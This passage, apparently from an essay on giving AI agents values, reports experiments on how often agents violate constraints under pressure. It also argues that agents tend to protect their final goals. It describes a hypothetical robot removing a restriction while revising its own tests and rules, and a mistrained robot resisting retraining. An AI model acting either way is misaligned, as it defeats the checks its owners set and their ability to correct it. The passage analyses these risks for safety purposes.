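It is unclear how to give an agent such a value. Wang and colleagues tried adding ethical frameworks to the prompt. A framework based on duties and rules lowered the violation rate from 70.3% to 65.6%, but one based on good character raised it to 92.9%, and one based on the best overall outcome raised it to 98.7%. Jiang and colleagues had GPT-4o review its plans for violations before acting. Under high pressure, it satisfied 52.9% of constraints, slightly fewer than without the review. These results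 are evidence against relying on a paragraph of ethics in a prompt. They are weaker evidence about values that a model acquires in training, because neither experiment varied those.

If training did succeed, the argument about shared sub-goals would partly favour the designer. Bostrom and Omohundro both expect agents to protect their final goals from change. A robot that values the family's access therefore has a reason to keep that value when it revises its own tests and rules, whereas a robot that treats the access only as a restriction has a reason to remove the restriction, because it lowers its score. But a robot that has wrongly learned to value bare worktops for their own sake also has a reason to resist retraining, so the owner still needs an off switch that the robot cannot affect.
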